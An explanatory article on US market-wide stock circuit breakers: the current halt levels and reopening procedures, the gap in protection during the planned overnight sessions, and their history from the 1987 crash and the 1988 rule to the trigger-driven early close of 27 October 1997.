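# Market-wide stock circuit breakers in the United States: halts at 7, 13 and 20 percent declines

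## How the current US market-wide halts work

A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that stops stock trading across a country when overall prices fall by a fixed amount in one day. In the United States, trading in all stocks and stock options stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7 percent below its previous close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and at 20 percent the market closes for the rest of the day. US exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988 in response to the crash of October 1987, and regulators approved the present three thresholds in 2012 as part of a redesign. In March 2020, trading halted at the 7 percent threshold four times in eight trading days.

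### Indexes, orders and liquidity

A stock index, such as the S&P 500, combines the prices of many stocks into one number. People mostly watch its percentage change, since its level means little in itself. Investors who want to bet on the whole market, or insure themselves against a fall in it, often trade index futures, which are contracts on the index's future value. The most important one here is the E-mini S&P 500 future, which trades nearly around the clock on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The CME is separate from the exchanges where stocks trade.

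A stock trades when a buy order matches a sell order. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, while a market order takes whatever price is available. Liquidity is the amount that people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, and it consists largely of limit orders near the current price. In a crash, many buyers withdraw their orders. Sell orders then outnumber buy orders, which traders call an order imbalance, and each further sale happens at a much lower price. The halts are meant for this situation, and the New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) describes them as procedures for a decline that "may exhaust market liquidity".

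Each exchange has the same market-wide halt rule in its own rulebook (at the NYSE it is Rule 7.12), and so does the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, including those who trade away from the exchanges. An exchange that wants to change a rule files a proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, which publishes it for comment and then decides whether to approve it. For example, Nasdaq filed its plan to trade overnight on 29 December 2025, the notice appeared in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, on 13 January, and the SEC approved the plan on 10 April. For the market-wide halts, the exchanges have to act together, because a halt on one exchange would be of little use if the same stock kept trading on another.

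### The three levels, with an example

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the rule. The exchanges and FINRA wrote the report at the SEC's request, with advisers from trading firms and asset managers. The table applies the rule to a day when the previous close was 7,000. All times are Eastern.

| | Fall from previous close | Trigger after a close of 7,000 | From 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
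|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt, at most once a day | Trading continues |
| Level 2 | 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt, at most once a day | Trading continues |
| Level 3 | 20% | 5,600 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Suppose the index falls to 6,510 at 11 a.m. This triggers a Level 1 halt, and trading can resume at 11:15 at the earliest. If the index then recovers to 6,600 and drops back to 6,510, trading continues, because a Level 1 halt can occur only once a day. At 2 p.m. the index falls to 6,090, which triggers a Level 2 halt until at least 2:15. After that, only a fall to 5,600 can halt the whole market again that day.

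If the index instead stays above 6,090 until 3:30 p.m. and then falls through it, there is no Level 2 halt. Trading continues until the normal close at 4 p.m. unless the index falls to 5,600. On days when the market closes early, the cut-off is earlier too, because Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* ties it to the last 35 minutes of regular trading. Because of the cut-off, an index that stood at 6,520 at 3:25 p.m., with no halt so far that day, could lose another 900 points before the close without a market-wide halt.

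All three triggers are measured from the previous close, even if the market has reopened at a different price after a halt. In the example, the index has to fall 420 points from Level 1 to reach Level 2, which is about 6.5 percent of its value at the first halt, and then another 490 points, or about 8 percent, to reach Level 3. The measurement restarts every day, so the index could fall 6 percent on five consecutive days, losing more than a quarter of its value, without triggering a halt. If the market closed at Level 3 with the index at 5,600, Nasdaq confirms that the usual 7, 13 and 20 percent would apply the next morning, which would put the new Level 1 trigger at 5,208. Rises don't trigger these halts, however steep they are.

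### One halt, step by step

Before the market opens, at 7 a.m. and again at 8 a.m., a securities information processor (SIP) calculates the three trigger values from the S&P 500's value at 4 p.m. on the previous trading day. SIPs gather quotes and trades from all the exchanges and send them out as one stream. There are two, one for Nasdaq-listed stocks and one for the rest, and the second monitors the index for market-wide halts. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new index value every second. S&P Dow Jones Indices, the private company that calculates the index, sends the values over three separate feeds so that the processor can switch if one fails.

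In the example, the first value at or below 6,510 arrives at 11:00:00. The processor sends out a message that the market has breached Level 1, and the other processor passes it on to its own subscribers. Each stock's primary listing exchange, the one where the company chose to list, then sends a separate halt message for that stock. In 2020 this meant more than 9,000 stocks and funds, by the MWCB Working Group's count. The halt applies whether or not a stock belongs to the S&P 500. The options exchanges stop trading when they receive these messages, and the NYSE's options markets cancel any trade that occurs after the halt has begun.

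The process is much less automatic at CME, the futures exchange. When a halt looks likely, the NYSE opens a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses. As of the Working Group's report, CME did not subscribe to the processors' data, so its staff halted index futures manually after hearing on the call that the index had crossed the threshold.

Nobody can trade during the 15 minutes, but most people can still send orders, which are held for the reopening. Nasdaq accepts orders in its own listed stocks throughout the halt and keeps earlier orders in place unless the customer cancels them. The NYSE treats orders according to whether they can take part in an auction. It keeps or accepts ordinary market orders and visible limit orders, cancels hidden ones, and rejects any order that requires immediate execution. For a stock listed elsewhere, both exchanges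 reject most new orders or send them to the listing exchange. This gathers each stock's waiting buyers and sellers on its listing exchange.

A reopening auction then matches buy and sell orders at a single price. Suppose a stock last traded at $50. Sellers have sent market orders for 1,000 shares and limit orders for 500 more at $48 or better. Buyers want 400 shares at up to $49, another 800 at up to $48 and another 900 at up to $47. At $49, only 400 shares could trade. At $47, 1,000 could trade, since the sellers with limits would drop out. At $48, 1,200 could trade, the most at any of the three prices, so all 1,200 trade at $48 and the stock reopens at that price. The 300 shares left unsold are the imbalance. Nasdaq publishes imbalance figures throughout the halt, which gives buyers time to notice that a stock is short of bids and to send some.

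The halt lasts at least 15 minutes, but a stock can take longer to reopen. Nasdaq will not run the auction if the price falls outside a collar, which starts at 5 percent either side of the last sale, or if market orders on one side would go unfilled. The stock in the example has a collar from $47.50 to $52.50, so $48 is within it. Had the orders pointed to $46, Nasdaq would have waited another five minutes, lowered the bottom of the collar to $45 and tried again. Two smaller exchanges in the NYSE group, NYSE Arca and NYSE American, work in a similar way. On the NYSE itself, a designated market maker, a firm responsible for trading in a given stock, can set the reopening price by hand, which may also take longer.

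Stocks therefore reopen individually. Other exchanges wait until the listing exchange has reopened a stock before they trade it, and options resume trading only after their underlying stock reopens. The NYSE exchanges run no reopening auctions after 3:50 p.m., so a stock that is still halted then stays halted until the closing auction. A Level 1 halt that began at 3:24 p.m. would end at 3:39 at the earliest, and a couple of five-minute extensions could use up the rest of that stock's ordinary trading day.

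The halts all depend on the S&P 500, an index calculated by a private company. The Working Group considered replacing it, and compared it with other indexes and with traded products such as the E-mini future or a fund that tracks the index. It kept the S&P 500, mainly because a brief imbalance in orders for a single product can move its price sharply, which could halt the whole market by mistake. An average over 500 companies is much less exposed to this.

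### Single-stock pauses and futures limits

Two other brakes operate alongside the market-wide halts, and news reports sometimes call all of them circuit breakers.

The limit up-limit down plan, which the exchanges and FINRA run jointly, pauses trading one stock at a time. Each stock has to trade within a band of permitted prices, which in regular hours moves with the stock's recent price. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, its listing exchange must pause trading, which then restarts with an auction. These pauses apply to rises as well as falls, regardless of what the rest of the market is doing. A stock can go straight from a market-wide halt into a pause of its own, often because its price has rebounded.

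The second is a limit on the price of index futures. Overnight, the E-mini S&P 500 future can't trade more than 7 percent down. A contract that has reached this floor is called limit-down. Unlike in a halt, people can still trade it at the floor or above, but it may stay at the floor for hours while everyone assumes the true price is lower. The limit was 5 percent until October 2020, when CME widened it to match Level 1.

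A market-wide halt in stocks also stops trading in index futures. Futures used to restart only when stocks did, according to a March 2020 summary on the legal site JD Supra. Since October 2020, CME has reopened them after 10 minutes, five minutes before any stock can trade. Having a price for the market as a whole is meant to help people decide what to pay for each stock in the auctions that follow.

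### The hours the rule covers

Market-wide halts apply only during regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. They don't apply in extended hours, as the trading firm Optiver notes in *5 things you should know about*. Nasdaq's extended sessions run from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. and from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. Level 3 can occur "at any time" during regular hours, but not before, because the processor starts monitoring the index at 9:30 a.m.

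This has mattered little so far, since most trading happens during the day. But several exchanges plan to add a session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., Sunday night to Friday morning. Stocks would then be tradable on exchanges for 23 hours a day, while the market-wide rule would apply for only six and a half of them. The new sessions had not begun as of 3 December 2026. Walia (2026), in *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies*, gave the scheduled start as Sunday 6 December and counted five exchanges with conditional SEC approval: Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X. Cboe (2026) lists what the sessions first require, including processors that can carry quotes and trades all night and a clearing house that can process trades in real time. The main New York Stock Exchange is keeping its present hours.

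Some overnight trading already takes place off the exchanges, on private venues such as Blue Ocean. SEC staff put this trading at 0.9 percent of US stock volume in August 2026, several times the level a year earlier, according to UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*, which relays a Euronews report.

### What protects the overnight sessions

The protection the SEC has approved for the new sessions applies to each stock separately. On 5 August 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved an addition to the limit up-limit down plan that sets price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The listing exchange takes two reference prices for each stock, the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The floor is 20 percent below the lower price, and the ceiling is 20 percent above the higher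 one. If a stock closed at $100 and its last such trade was at $90, it could trade between $72 and $120 that night. Low-priced stocks have a minimum width, which is $3 each way if the close was at least $1. A stock with both reference prices at $10 therefore gets a range of $7 to $13 instead of $8 to $12. The exchanges expect the bands to start on the same night as the sessions.

A stock that hits its price band overnight does not pause, but trading venues must prevent trades and displayed prices beyond the band. If orders keep arriving outside the band, or something else seems badly wrong, the listing exchange may choose to halt the stock until the session ends at 4 a.m. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges explained that a daytime pause works because it ends in an auction with plenty of orders, and that they expect too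 few people to be trading at night for an auction to produce a sensible price. A year earlier, in *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* (2025), MEMX questioned whether halts add anything once fixed price bands are in place.

Using trades on Blue Ocean, the exchanges estimated that the bands would affect about one stock or fund a night on average, and no S&P 500 stocks. That seems plausible for a typical night, but it gives little idea of what would happen in a general panic. The exchanges treat the arrangement as temporary and plan to study the first months of data and have a second version, with bands that move during the night, in place by the last quarter of 2027.

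The order doesn't create a market-wide halt, and the existing rule doesn't cover these hours, so no automatic market-wide halt will apply overnight. *Extended Trading Hours*, from the industry association SIFMA, still lists circuit breakers suited to continuous trading among the open questions. One unresolved issue is when a Level 3 halt would end. The published procedures of both NYSE and Nasdaq lift it shortly before 4 a.m. on the next trading day, which made sense when trading began at 4 a.m. Under the new timetable, the next trading day begins at 9 p.m. the evening before. Read literally, the procedures would keep stocks halted through that first night, but both were written before the new sessions, and the exchanges may well revise them.

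Suppose the S&P 500 closes at 7,000 and terrible news arrives at 10 p.m. The E-mini future falls to its 7 percent limit and stays there. Individual stocks can keep falling until they reach their price bands, about 20 percent below their closing prices. If the whole market fell that far, the loss would be on the scale of Level 3, but no index trigger would halt trading. Listing exchanges could still halt stocks at their discretion. The bands lapse at 4 a.m. because the exchanges want prices to respond freely to company announcements made before the open. The market-wide rule applies again only at 9:30 a.m., when the processor resumes comparing the index with 7,000. If the losses lasted until then, a Level 1 halt would follow almost as soon as enough stocks had opened for the index to reflect them.

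## The crash of October 1987 and the first two halt levels

The United States had no market-wide circuit breaker on Monday 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies and then the usual measure of the market, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, to 1,738. The two worst days of the 1929 crash brought falls of 12.8 and 11.7 percent. The Dow had already dropped 6 percent in the week of 5 October 1987 and 9 percent in the week after. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide halts a year after the crash. Their designers were at least as worried about the breakdown in trading on 19 and 20 October as about investors' losses.

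### Two days of disorder

President Reagan asked a five-member commission, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), to investigate the crash. It traced the first losses to an unexpectedly large trade deficit, which pushed up interest rates, and to a tax proposal in Congress that hurt the shares of likely takeover targets. The commission believed the decline became a crash because a few large institutions then sold heavily at whatever price they could get.

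Many of these institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more stocks or index futures as the market falls, to limit losses. This can work for a single fund as long as others are willing to buy. In *Testimony of the Honorable George D. Gould* (1988), the Treasury's under secretary for finance gave Congress an SEC staff estimate that investors had committed at least $55 billion to such strategies by the time of the crash. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold futures worth another $2.8 billion. Other traders guessed that more of these orders were coming and sold ahead of them.

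The exchanges' systems could not keep up. The New York Stock Exchange could handle an estimated 400 million shares a day, but volume during the crash reached 608 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Circuit Breaker' Proposed to Limit Markets' Volatility*. The SEC staff's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), which also looks back at 1987, describes frequent delays on the Monday in reporting both quotes and completed trades. Traders were therefore deciding whether to sell based on outdated prices. DOT, the exchange's electronic system for routing orders, was so clogged after midday that traders who depended on fast execution could no longer use it.

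On Tuesday 20 October, prices fell sharply again until about midday. Sell orders outnumbered buy orders so heavily that trading stopped in one stock after another. Several large futures exchanges and the major options exchanges also suspended trading, without coordinating with each other or with the stock exchanges. Rumours circulated that some clearing houses and several large trading firms had failed.

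The rumours were frightening because a clearing house stands between buyer and seller. It collects money from those who have lost and pays it to those who have gained, so it may fail if too many losers cannot pay. In an example from the task force, a professional hedger could buy an S&P 500 futures contract covering $130,000 of stock with a deposit of $7,500. Each index point was worth $500. The Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998) puts the crash-day fall in the future at 80.75 points, so the holder of one contract lost about $40,400, more than five times that deposit. No clearing house defaulted, but the fear that one might led some market makers to cut back their trading, which left even fewer buyers. The Federal Reserve supported the supply of credit, prices rallied on Tuesday afternoon, and the Dow ended the day up 6 percent.

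### The argument for planned halts

The task force delivered its findings on 8 January 1988 in the Brady Report, named after its chairman, the investment banker Nicholas Brady. Among other measures, it recommended circuit breakers, a term it used broadly for trading halts, price limits and similar restraints.

The task force mainly argued that markets had already halted in October, but without a plan. Order systems had jammed, phone lines were overloaded, exchanges had improvised halts, and some dealers had stopped responding to customers. These "ad hoc circuit breakers", as the task force called them, came about because a market can absorb only so much selling when there are few buyers. The task force argued that if trading was going to stop anyway, it was better for everyone to stop at the same time, under a rule they knew in advance, than to depend on "the unavoidable circuit breakers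 of chaos and system failure".

This argument for halts doesn't depend on their preventing a fall in prices. Gould, who chaired the group that turned the idea into a specific proposal, told Congress that the aim was to replace unplanned halts with planned ones without making interruptions more frequent. He added that nobody could legislate against market declines, and he quoted a public letter in which Brady made the same point: "The market will always seek its level ground". When the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), approved the rule, they also said it was not an attempt to keep prices from reaching new levels.

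The argument for a planned halt is strongest when trading is close to breaking down. In a steep but orderly fall there is no chaotic stop to replace, so a planned halt is just an extra interruption. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, accepted this, telling reporters that he didn't want to interfere with an orderly market "which happens to be weak and dropping sharply". But the designers chose a trigger based only on how far prices had fallen. A large fall was a rough sign of a breakdown, and they had little more than one modern crash to help them judge how large it should be.

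Some of the disorder also came from computer and telephone problems, which the exchanges could fix directly. The Los Angeles Times reported that the New York Stock Exchange was preparing to handle 600 million shares a day in 1988 and a billion by late 1989. The added capacity would make late reports and lost orders less likely in the next crash, but it would not bring in buyers, so the argument for halts based on one-sided selling still applied.

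### What people were meant to do during a halt

The task force also expected a pause to give firms and clearing houses time to settle what they owed each other and check that everyone was solvent. Fear of default had driven market makers away in October, so an hour of checking might bring some of them back.

Exchanges could also publish their order imbalances during the halt to attract buyers, as Nasdaq does now. The SEC approved the rule hoping that a halt would let buying and selling rebalance and give investors a reasonable chance to hear about a dramatic fall and respond.

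The task force also hoped that circuit breakers would discourage funds from adopting portfolio insurance long before any crash. Portfolio insurers had assumed that they could always sell huge amounts quickly, which the task force called an "illusion of liquidity". If pension funds knew in advance that trading would stop after a large fall, they would find it harder to believe in a strategy that required them to sell throughout one. With fewer funds using such strategies, there would be less automatic selling for the market to absorb.

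The designers also hoped that halts would have some effect on prices. The task force wrote of inhibiting panic, and SEC chairman David Ruder's *Statement to the President by Chairman Ruder on the Interim Report* (1988) described coordinated halts as protection against it. Gould explained how the whole package of reforms might affect prices. In a crisis, investors who doubt that they will receive their money on time demand a lower price before they buy. If they trusted the payment system, that part of the fall might be smaller. This is plausible, but in 1988 it was a prediction, since no US market-wide halt had yet taken place. There was more evidence for replacing chaotic stops, which had just occurred during the crash.

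### Why stocks, options and futures had to stop together

The task force concluded that stocks, stock options and index futures were economically one market, even though they traded on different exchanges under different regulators. The closest link between them was index arbitrage, the practice of buying whichever is cheaper, the future or the stocks, and selling the other.

Suppose the S&P 500 stands at 260 and its future at 250. Leaving aside interest and dividends, an arbitrageur can buy the future, sell the stocks and make a profit when the two prices meet. The purchases support the price of the future, while the sales push stock prices down. This is how heavy selling of futures in Chicago spread to stocks in New York, and why many people blamed arbitrage for the crash.

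When DOT became overloaded on 19 October, arbitrageurs could no longer sell baskets of stocks quickly, so they stopped buying futures. The task force found that the futures market had lost much-needed buyers and that futures fell to a discount to stocks, which put downward pressure on stock prices. With arbitrage no longer linking them, both markets came close to free fall. A halt in stocks alone could have a similar effect, because investors who wanted to reduce risk would turn to futures, where the usual arbitrage buyers would be missing.

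During the week of the crash, trading halts in individual stocks forced halts in the options on those stocks, but the Chicago Board Options Exchange had no clear rule on when to halt them. In a letter and staff memorandum to the Senate Banking Committee, the SEC (1988) noted that clearer conditions for these halts would have reduced the confusion.

The memorandum also covers a narrower restriction that the New York Stock Exchange tried in the spring of 1988. The exchange barred index arbitrage orders from its automated systems on days when the Dow had moved 50 points. SEC staff studied the restriction's effect on 6 April, when the Dow rose 64 points, and 14 April, when it fell 101. They found it largely ineffective because firms sent the orders to the exchange by hand, which the rule allowed.

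The task force recommended that a single agency oversee matters that affected more than one market, and it suggested the Federal Reserve. The administration instead relied on the existing regulators to agree with each other.

### The rule of October 1988

The task force had recommended halts without saying when they should begin or how long they should last. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which the White House set up in March 1988, worked out those details (Reagan Library, 1988). Its members were Gould, Greenspan, Ruder and Wendy Gramm, who chaired the CFTC. In their interim report that May, they proposed that all US markets for stocks, options and futures stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from its previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400 (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1998).

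The triggers were set in points, so the percentage declines they represented depended on the level of the Dow. In May 1988, 250 and 400 points equaled about 12 and 20 percent. By the time the rule took effect, 400 points equaled about 19 percent.

| Fall in the Dow from previous close | Length of halt | Percentage fall, May 1988 | Percentage fall, October 1988 | Shortened reopening if triggered between |
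|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 points | 1 hour | about 12% | about 12% | 3 p.m. and 3:30 p.m. |
| 400 points | 2 hours | about 20% | about 19% | 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. |

The last column covers halts that would otherwise have lasted until the normal 4 p.m. close or later. In these cases the exchanges could use a quicker reopening procedure to resume trading before the close, or at least to set closing prices.

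The group wanted halts to be rare. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Dow had fallen more than 250 points in a day only once, on 19 October 1987. Based on the task force's figures for closing prices, the only other one-day fall of at least 12 percent since the early 1920s was on 28 October 1929.

The use of two halts seems to follow from their purpose. Trading had to resume after the first hour so that prices could settle at a new level, but the selling might then resume too. In a crash as deep as the one in 1987, a single trigger at 12 percent would have let the market fall another 10 percentage points without a further pause, and a single trigger at 20 percent would have come after most of the decline. The longer second halt also gave firms more time to check who could pay, when losses would be much larger.

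The 1988 rule would have halted trading twice on 19 October 1987. The Dow had closed at about 2,246 the previous Friday, so the triggers would have been at 1,996 and 1,846. It closed at 1,738 on the 19th. Unlike the present rule, the 1988 rule had no third level that closed the market for the day. If the second halt had ended before 4 p.m., the Dow could still have fallen the remaining 108 points or more without another market-wide halt.

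The SEC approved the rule on 18 October 1988 for the New York and American stock exchanges, the Chicago Board Options Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which supervised trading away from the exchanges. It took effect on 20 October, exactly a year after the markets had nearly shut down. The New York Stock Exchange adopted it as a one-year pilot. The futures exchanges submitted matching rules to the CFTC. Some smaller stock exchanges followed, the last of them approved in January 1989, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1996).

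Milder restraints applied well before the Dow fell 250 points. If the S&P 500 future dropped 12 points, equivalent to about 96 points on the Dow, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange barred it from trading lower for half an hour. The New York Stock Exchange meanwhile held computer-driven orders for baskets of stocks in a separate file for five minutes so that buy and sell orders could be paired off. If too large an imbalance remained in a stock, trading in it stopped. The SEC called these measures "shock absorbers" and treated them separately from the circuit breakers.

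### Objections and replies

When the Brady Report came out in January, traders generally thought its proposals were too radical, according to the Associated Press' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel's Crash Analysis* reported that John Phelan, head of the New York Stock Exchange, agreed with much of the analysis but did not endorse additional circuit breakers. By July, his exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were jointly proposing the 250 and 400 point halts, and the debate had shifted to the details.

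The task force accepted the objection that halts trap people who want to sell, and conceded that they could also disrupt hedging. A fund that plans to reduce its holdings step by step as prices fall can't do so while trading is stopped, and has to carry the risk until it resumes. The task force replied that violent markets stop anyway. An investor whose order was stuck in DOT was already trapped, and didn't know for how long. This argument is strong for a day like 20 October, but weak when the market has fallen 12 percent and orders are still going through normally.

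Critics also feared that investors would sell sooner to avoid being trapped by a halt. In the Los Angeles Times' *Plan for Market Circuit Breakers Draws Criticism* (1988), Jack Barbanel, the head of futures trading at a New York brokerage, pointed to the shutdowns of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in October 1987. He said prices on both fell faster after trading resumed because investors were afraid. A New York Stock Exchange spokeswoman answered that the new plan stated when trading would resume, which would help to calm investors. Neither side had much evidence. Barbanel's examples were improvised closures, so they were weak evidence about halts with a known end, and nobody could tell how far prices would have fallen had those exchanges stayed open. The New York Stock Exchange had never tried a planned market-wide halt.

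Another problem was that, while trading is stopped, no new trades show what a stock is worth, and orders at many different prices pile up. Market professionals told the Los Angeles Times that this would make it very hard to choose a reopening price without leaving some traders feeling cheated. The task force saw the accumulated orders as useful information, provided that exchanges made the imbalances public. Continuous trading had not given investors reliable prices in October 1987 either, because prices were reported late.

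The fear that selling would move elsewhere was harder to answer, because coordinated halts could prevent this only if every market took part. The NASD at first refused. Its board voted "overwhelmingly" against circuit breakers in March and again in May, and in July its president saw no sign that the board would change its position. The NASD agreed by October, when it submitted its own rule to the SEC. Foreign markets remained outside the agreement. Gould warned that business would move to Toronto, Tokyo or London if Congress tried to outlaw particular products or trading strategies. Investors who wanted to sell during a US halt might also turn to those markets, although a very rare halt of an hour or two gave them much less incentive to move than a permanent ban would.

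Other critics thought the halts would come far too late. Jeffrey Lane, the president of the brokerage Shearson Lehman Hutton, complained that the exchanges were waiting for the market to break before trying to fix it. Robert Kirby, an investment manager who had served on the task force, called the 250-point trigger "tokenism". He wanted to experiment with something like a 15-minute halt after a fall of 100 points, about 5 percent at the time, so that traders would come to see halts as routine.

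Frequent short halts would have given the exchanges practice, but they would also have interrupted trading on many more ordinary bad days, such as 14 April 1988, when the Dow fell 101 points. Gould told Congress that markets had to be free to adjust to new prices, and that narrow limits that kept shutting them down could themselves cause disruption.

### The quarterly review

The Working Group knew that triggers set in points would go out of date as the Dow moved. In its May 1988 report, it called for a review every quarter to keep them close to 12 and 20 percent. But the exchanges adopted a rule with no formula for adjusting the triggers, so each change would require them to agree on new figures and submit them to the regulators. Triggers stated as percentages would have adjusted automatically.

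Any reviews that took place left the triggers at 250 and 400 points. The exchanges with pilot programmes repeatedly renewed those programmes while the Dow more than doubled, from about 2,148 in late 1988 to nearly 5,585 by March 1996 (Los Angeles Times, 1996). By July 1996, according to the SEC, the two triggers equalled falls of 4.5 and 7 percent. The whole market would now halt at a slightly smaller percentage fall than the one at which Kirby had wanted his routine 15-minute halts.

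## Outdated point triggers and the early close of 27 October 1997

The Dow more than tripled in the nine years after the first market-wide halt rules took effect, but the exchanges raised the point triggers only once, by about 40 percent. The rules first stopped trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down only about 4.5 percent and the exchanges were handling orders without much trouble.

### How the triggers shrank

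The table shows each trigger divided by the level of the Dow. The levels for 1996 and February 1997 are approximate, worked back from percentages in the SEC staff's study, the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* and the 1998 *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

| Date | Level of the Dow | Lower trigger | Higher trigger | Gap between them |
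|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 2,137 | 250 points, 12% | 400 points, 19% | 7.0% |
| 13 October 1989 | 2,760 | 250 points, 9.1% | 400 points, 14.5% | 5.4% |
| July 1996 | about 5,600 | 250 points, 4.5% | 400 points, 7% | 2.7% |
| November 1996 | about 6,100 | 250 points, 4.1% | 400 points, 6.6% | 2.5% |
| February 1997 | about 6,500 | 350 points, 5.4% | 550 points, 8.5% | 3.1% |
| 27 October 1997 | 7,715 | 350 points, 4.5% | 550 points, 7.1% | 2.6% |

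To keep the original percentages in July 1996, the exchanges would have needed triggers of about 670 and 1,060 points. The gap between the triggers had also narrowed in percentage terms. In 1988, after the one-hour halt, the Dow had to lose another 7 percent of its previous close to trigger a second halt. By October 1997, it had to lose only another 2.6 percent, which can happen in minutes when investors are nervous.

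The triggers were still fairly high in percentage terms on Friday 13 October 1989, when the Dow fell 190.58 points, or 6.91 percent, mostly in the last 90 minutes of trading. The fall was about 60 points short of the 250-point trigger, so there was no market-wide halt. On Monday, the Dow lost another 2.5 percent in the first 40 minutes, then rallied to end the day up 3.4 percent. By July 1996, a fall of 6.91 percent would have set off the first halt and come very close to the second.

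By 1997, the New York Stock Exchange had not adjusted the triggers for its milder restraints. It restricted index arbitrage whenever the Dow moved 50 points in a day, which was 2.3 to 2.7 percent in 1988 but only 0.6 to 0.8 percent in 1997, according to figures from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998). By then, the restriction took effect more than once per trading day on average. A 12-point fall in the S&P 500 future set off a five-minute delay for computer-driven orders. This happened 37 times in 1997, but since 1988 the delay had never revealed an imbalance big enough to justify stopping a stock. The exchange had foreseen the problem, since its original proposal for the 50-point restriction allowed it to adjust the figure to stay near 2.5 percent.

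### Requests for higher triggers

By 1995, the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, were concerned about the market-wide triggers, and in early 1996 they began to review the rule with the exchanges. Levitt cited a March 1996 Wall Street Journal headline about circuit breakers that had almost shut down trading the previous Friday.

In July 1996 the two agencies approved the first significant changes, which shortened the halts but kept the same triggers. The halt at 250 points was cut from an hour to 30 minutes, and the halt at 400 points from two hours to one. The changes also removed the shortened reopening procedure that the 1988 rule had provided for halts late in the day. Shorter halts reduced the harm from stopping the market unnecessarily but did not make unnecessary halts less likely.

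When the SEC approved the shorter halts, it encouraged the exchanges to raise the triggers. It asked again that October, when it extended the rule for another six months. The Los Angeles Times reported that the commission "strongly urges" the markets to agree on higher triggers, so that trading would stop only in declines of "historic proportions".

The exchanges settled on triggers of 350 and 550 points, which the SEC approved on 31 January 1997 for one year. Levitt put these at 5.4 and 8.5 percent of the Dow, still less than half the original percentages. The SEC called the change a substantial improvement and planned to develop a procedure to review the triggers at least once a year. The Dow rose by almost another fifth before any review had changed the triggers. On 27 October the 350-point trigger equalled 4.54 percent of the Dow, almost exactly the figure the SEC had considered too low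 15 months earlier.

### 27 October by the clock

The Dow had reached a record of 8,259 on 6 August 1997, up 28 percent since the start of the year. Meanwhile, a currency crisis was spreading from Thailand through East Asia. On 23 October, Hong Kong sharply raised interest rates to defend its currency, and its main stock index fell 10.4 percent. Investors worried that weaker Asian economies would cut the profits of US companies, whose shares were already expensive. The Dow closed at 7,715.41 on Friday 24 October, so trading on Monday would halt if the index fell to 7,365 and again if it fell to 7,165.

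The SEC staff's reconstruction gives the following times for the Monday, all Eastern.

| Time | Fall in the Dow from Friday's close | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9:41 a.m. | 81 points (1.05%) | Prices dip after the open |
| 10:14 a.m. | about 25 points | The market recovers most of the loss |
| 11:30 a.m. | 183 points (2.37%) | Lowest point of the morning |
| 12:00 p.m. | 115 points (1.50%) | Another partial recovery |
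| 1:59 p.m. | 344 points (4.45%) | The Dow comes within seven points of the trigger |
| 2:10 p.m. | 273 points (3.54%) | Prices recover by about 70 points |
| 2:36 p.m. | 354 points (4.59%) | A 30-minute halt begins |
| 3:06 p.m. | | Trading resumes |
| 3:30 p.m. | 550 points (7.13%) | A one-hour halt begins, which ends the session |

Trading stopped in stocks, stock options and index futures, while Treasury bonds and currencies continued to trade. *Dow's drop sparks curbs* (Liu, 1997) reported that some traders cheered when the first halt began. Stocks reopened smoothly at 3:06, and the Dow stayed within a range of about seven points for three minutes. Around 3:10, the S&P 500 future began to fall, losing 15 points in eight minutes. Stocks followed it down, and the Dow lost 200 points in less than half an hour.

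The halt at 550 points was meant to last an hour, but it began 30 minutes before the normal 4 p.m. close, so trading could not resume that day. Including the earlier halt, investors lost one hour of the six-and-a-half-hour trading day. Even if the exchanges had kept the shortened reopening procedure from 1988, it would not have saved the last half-hour, because for the higher trigger it covered only halts that began between 2 and 3 p.m.

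After late trade reports, the Dow's final loss was 554.26 points, or 7.18 percent. It was the largest point loss up to that time, but only the tenth-largest percentage loss since 1915. Liu quoted a strategist who called the drop orderly and a fund manager who said, "I don't see how 500 points can be very orderly."

US index futures traded overnight at or near the lowest price their limits allowed. Stocks fell again on Tuesday morning, and by 10:06 the Dow was down another 188 points, or 2.6 percent. It was above Monday's close by 10:25 and finished 337 points higher, a gain of 4.7 percent that recovered about three-fifths of Monday's loss. More than a billion shares traded on each of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, a record for both.

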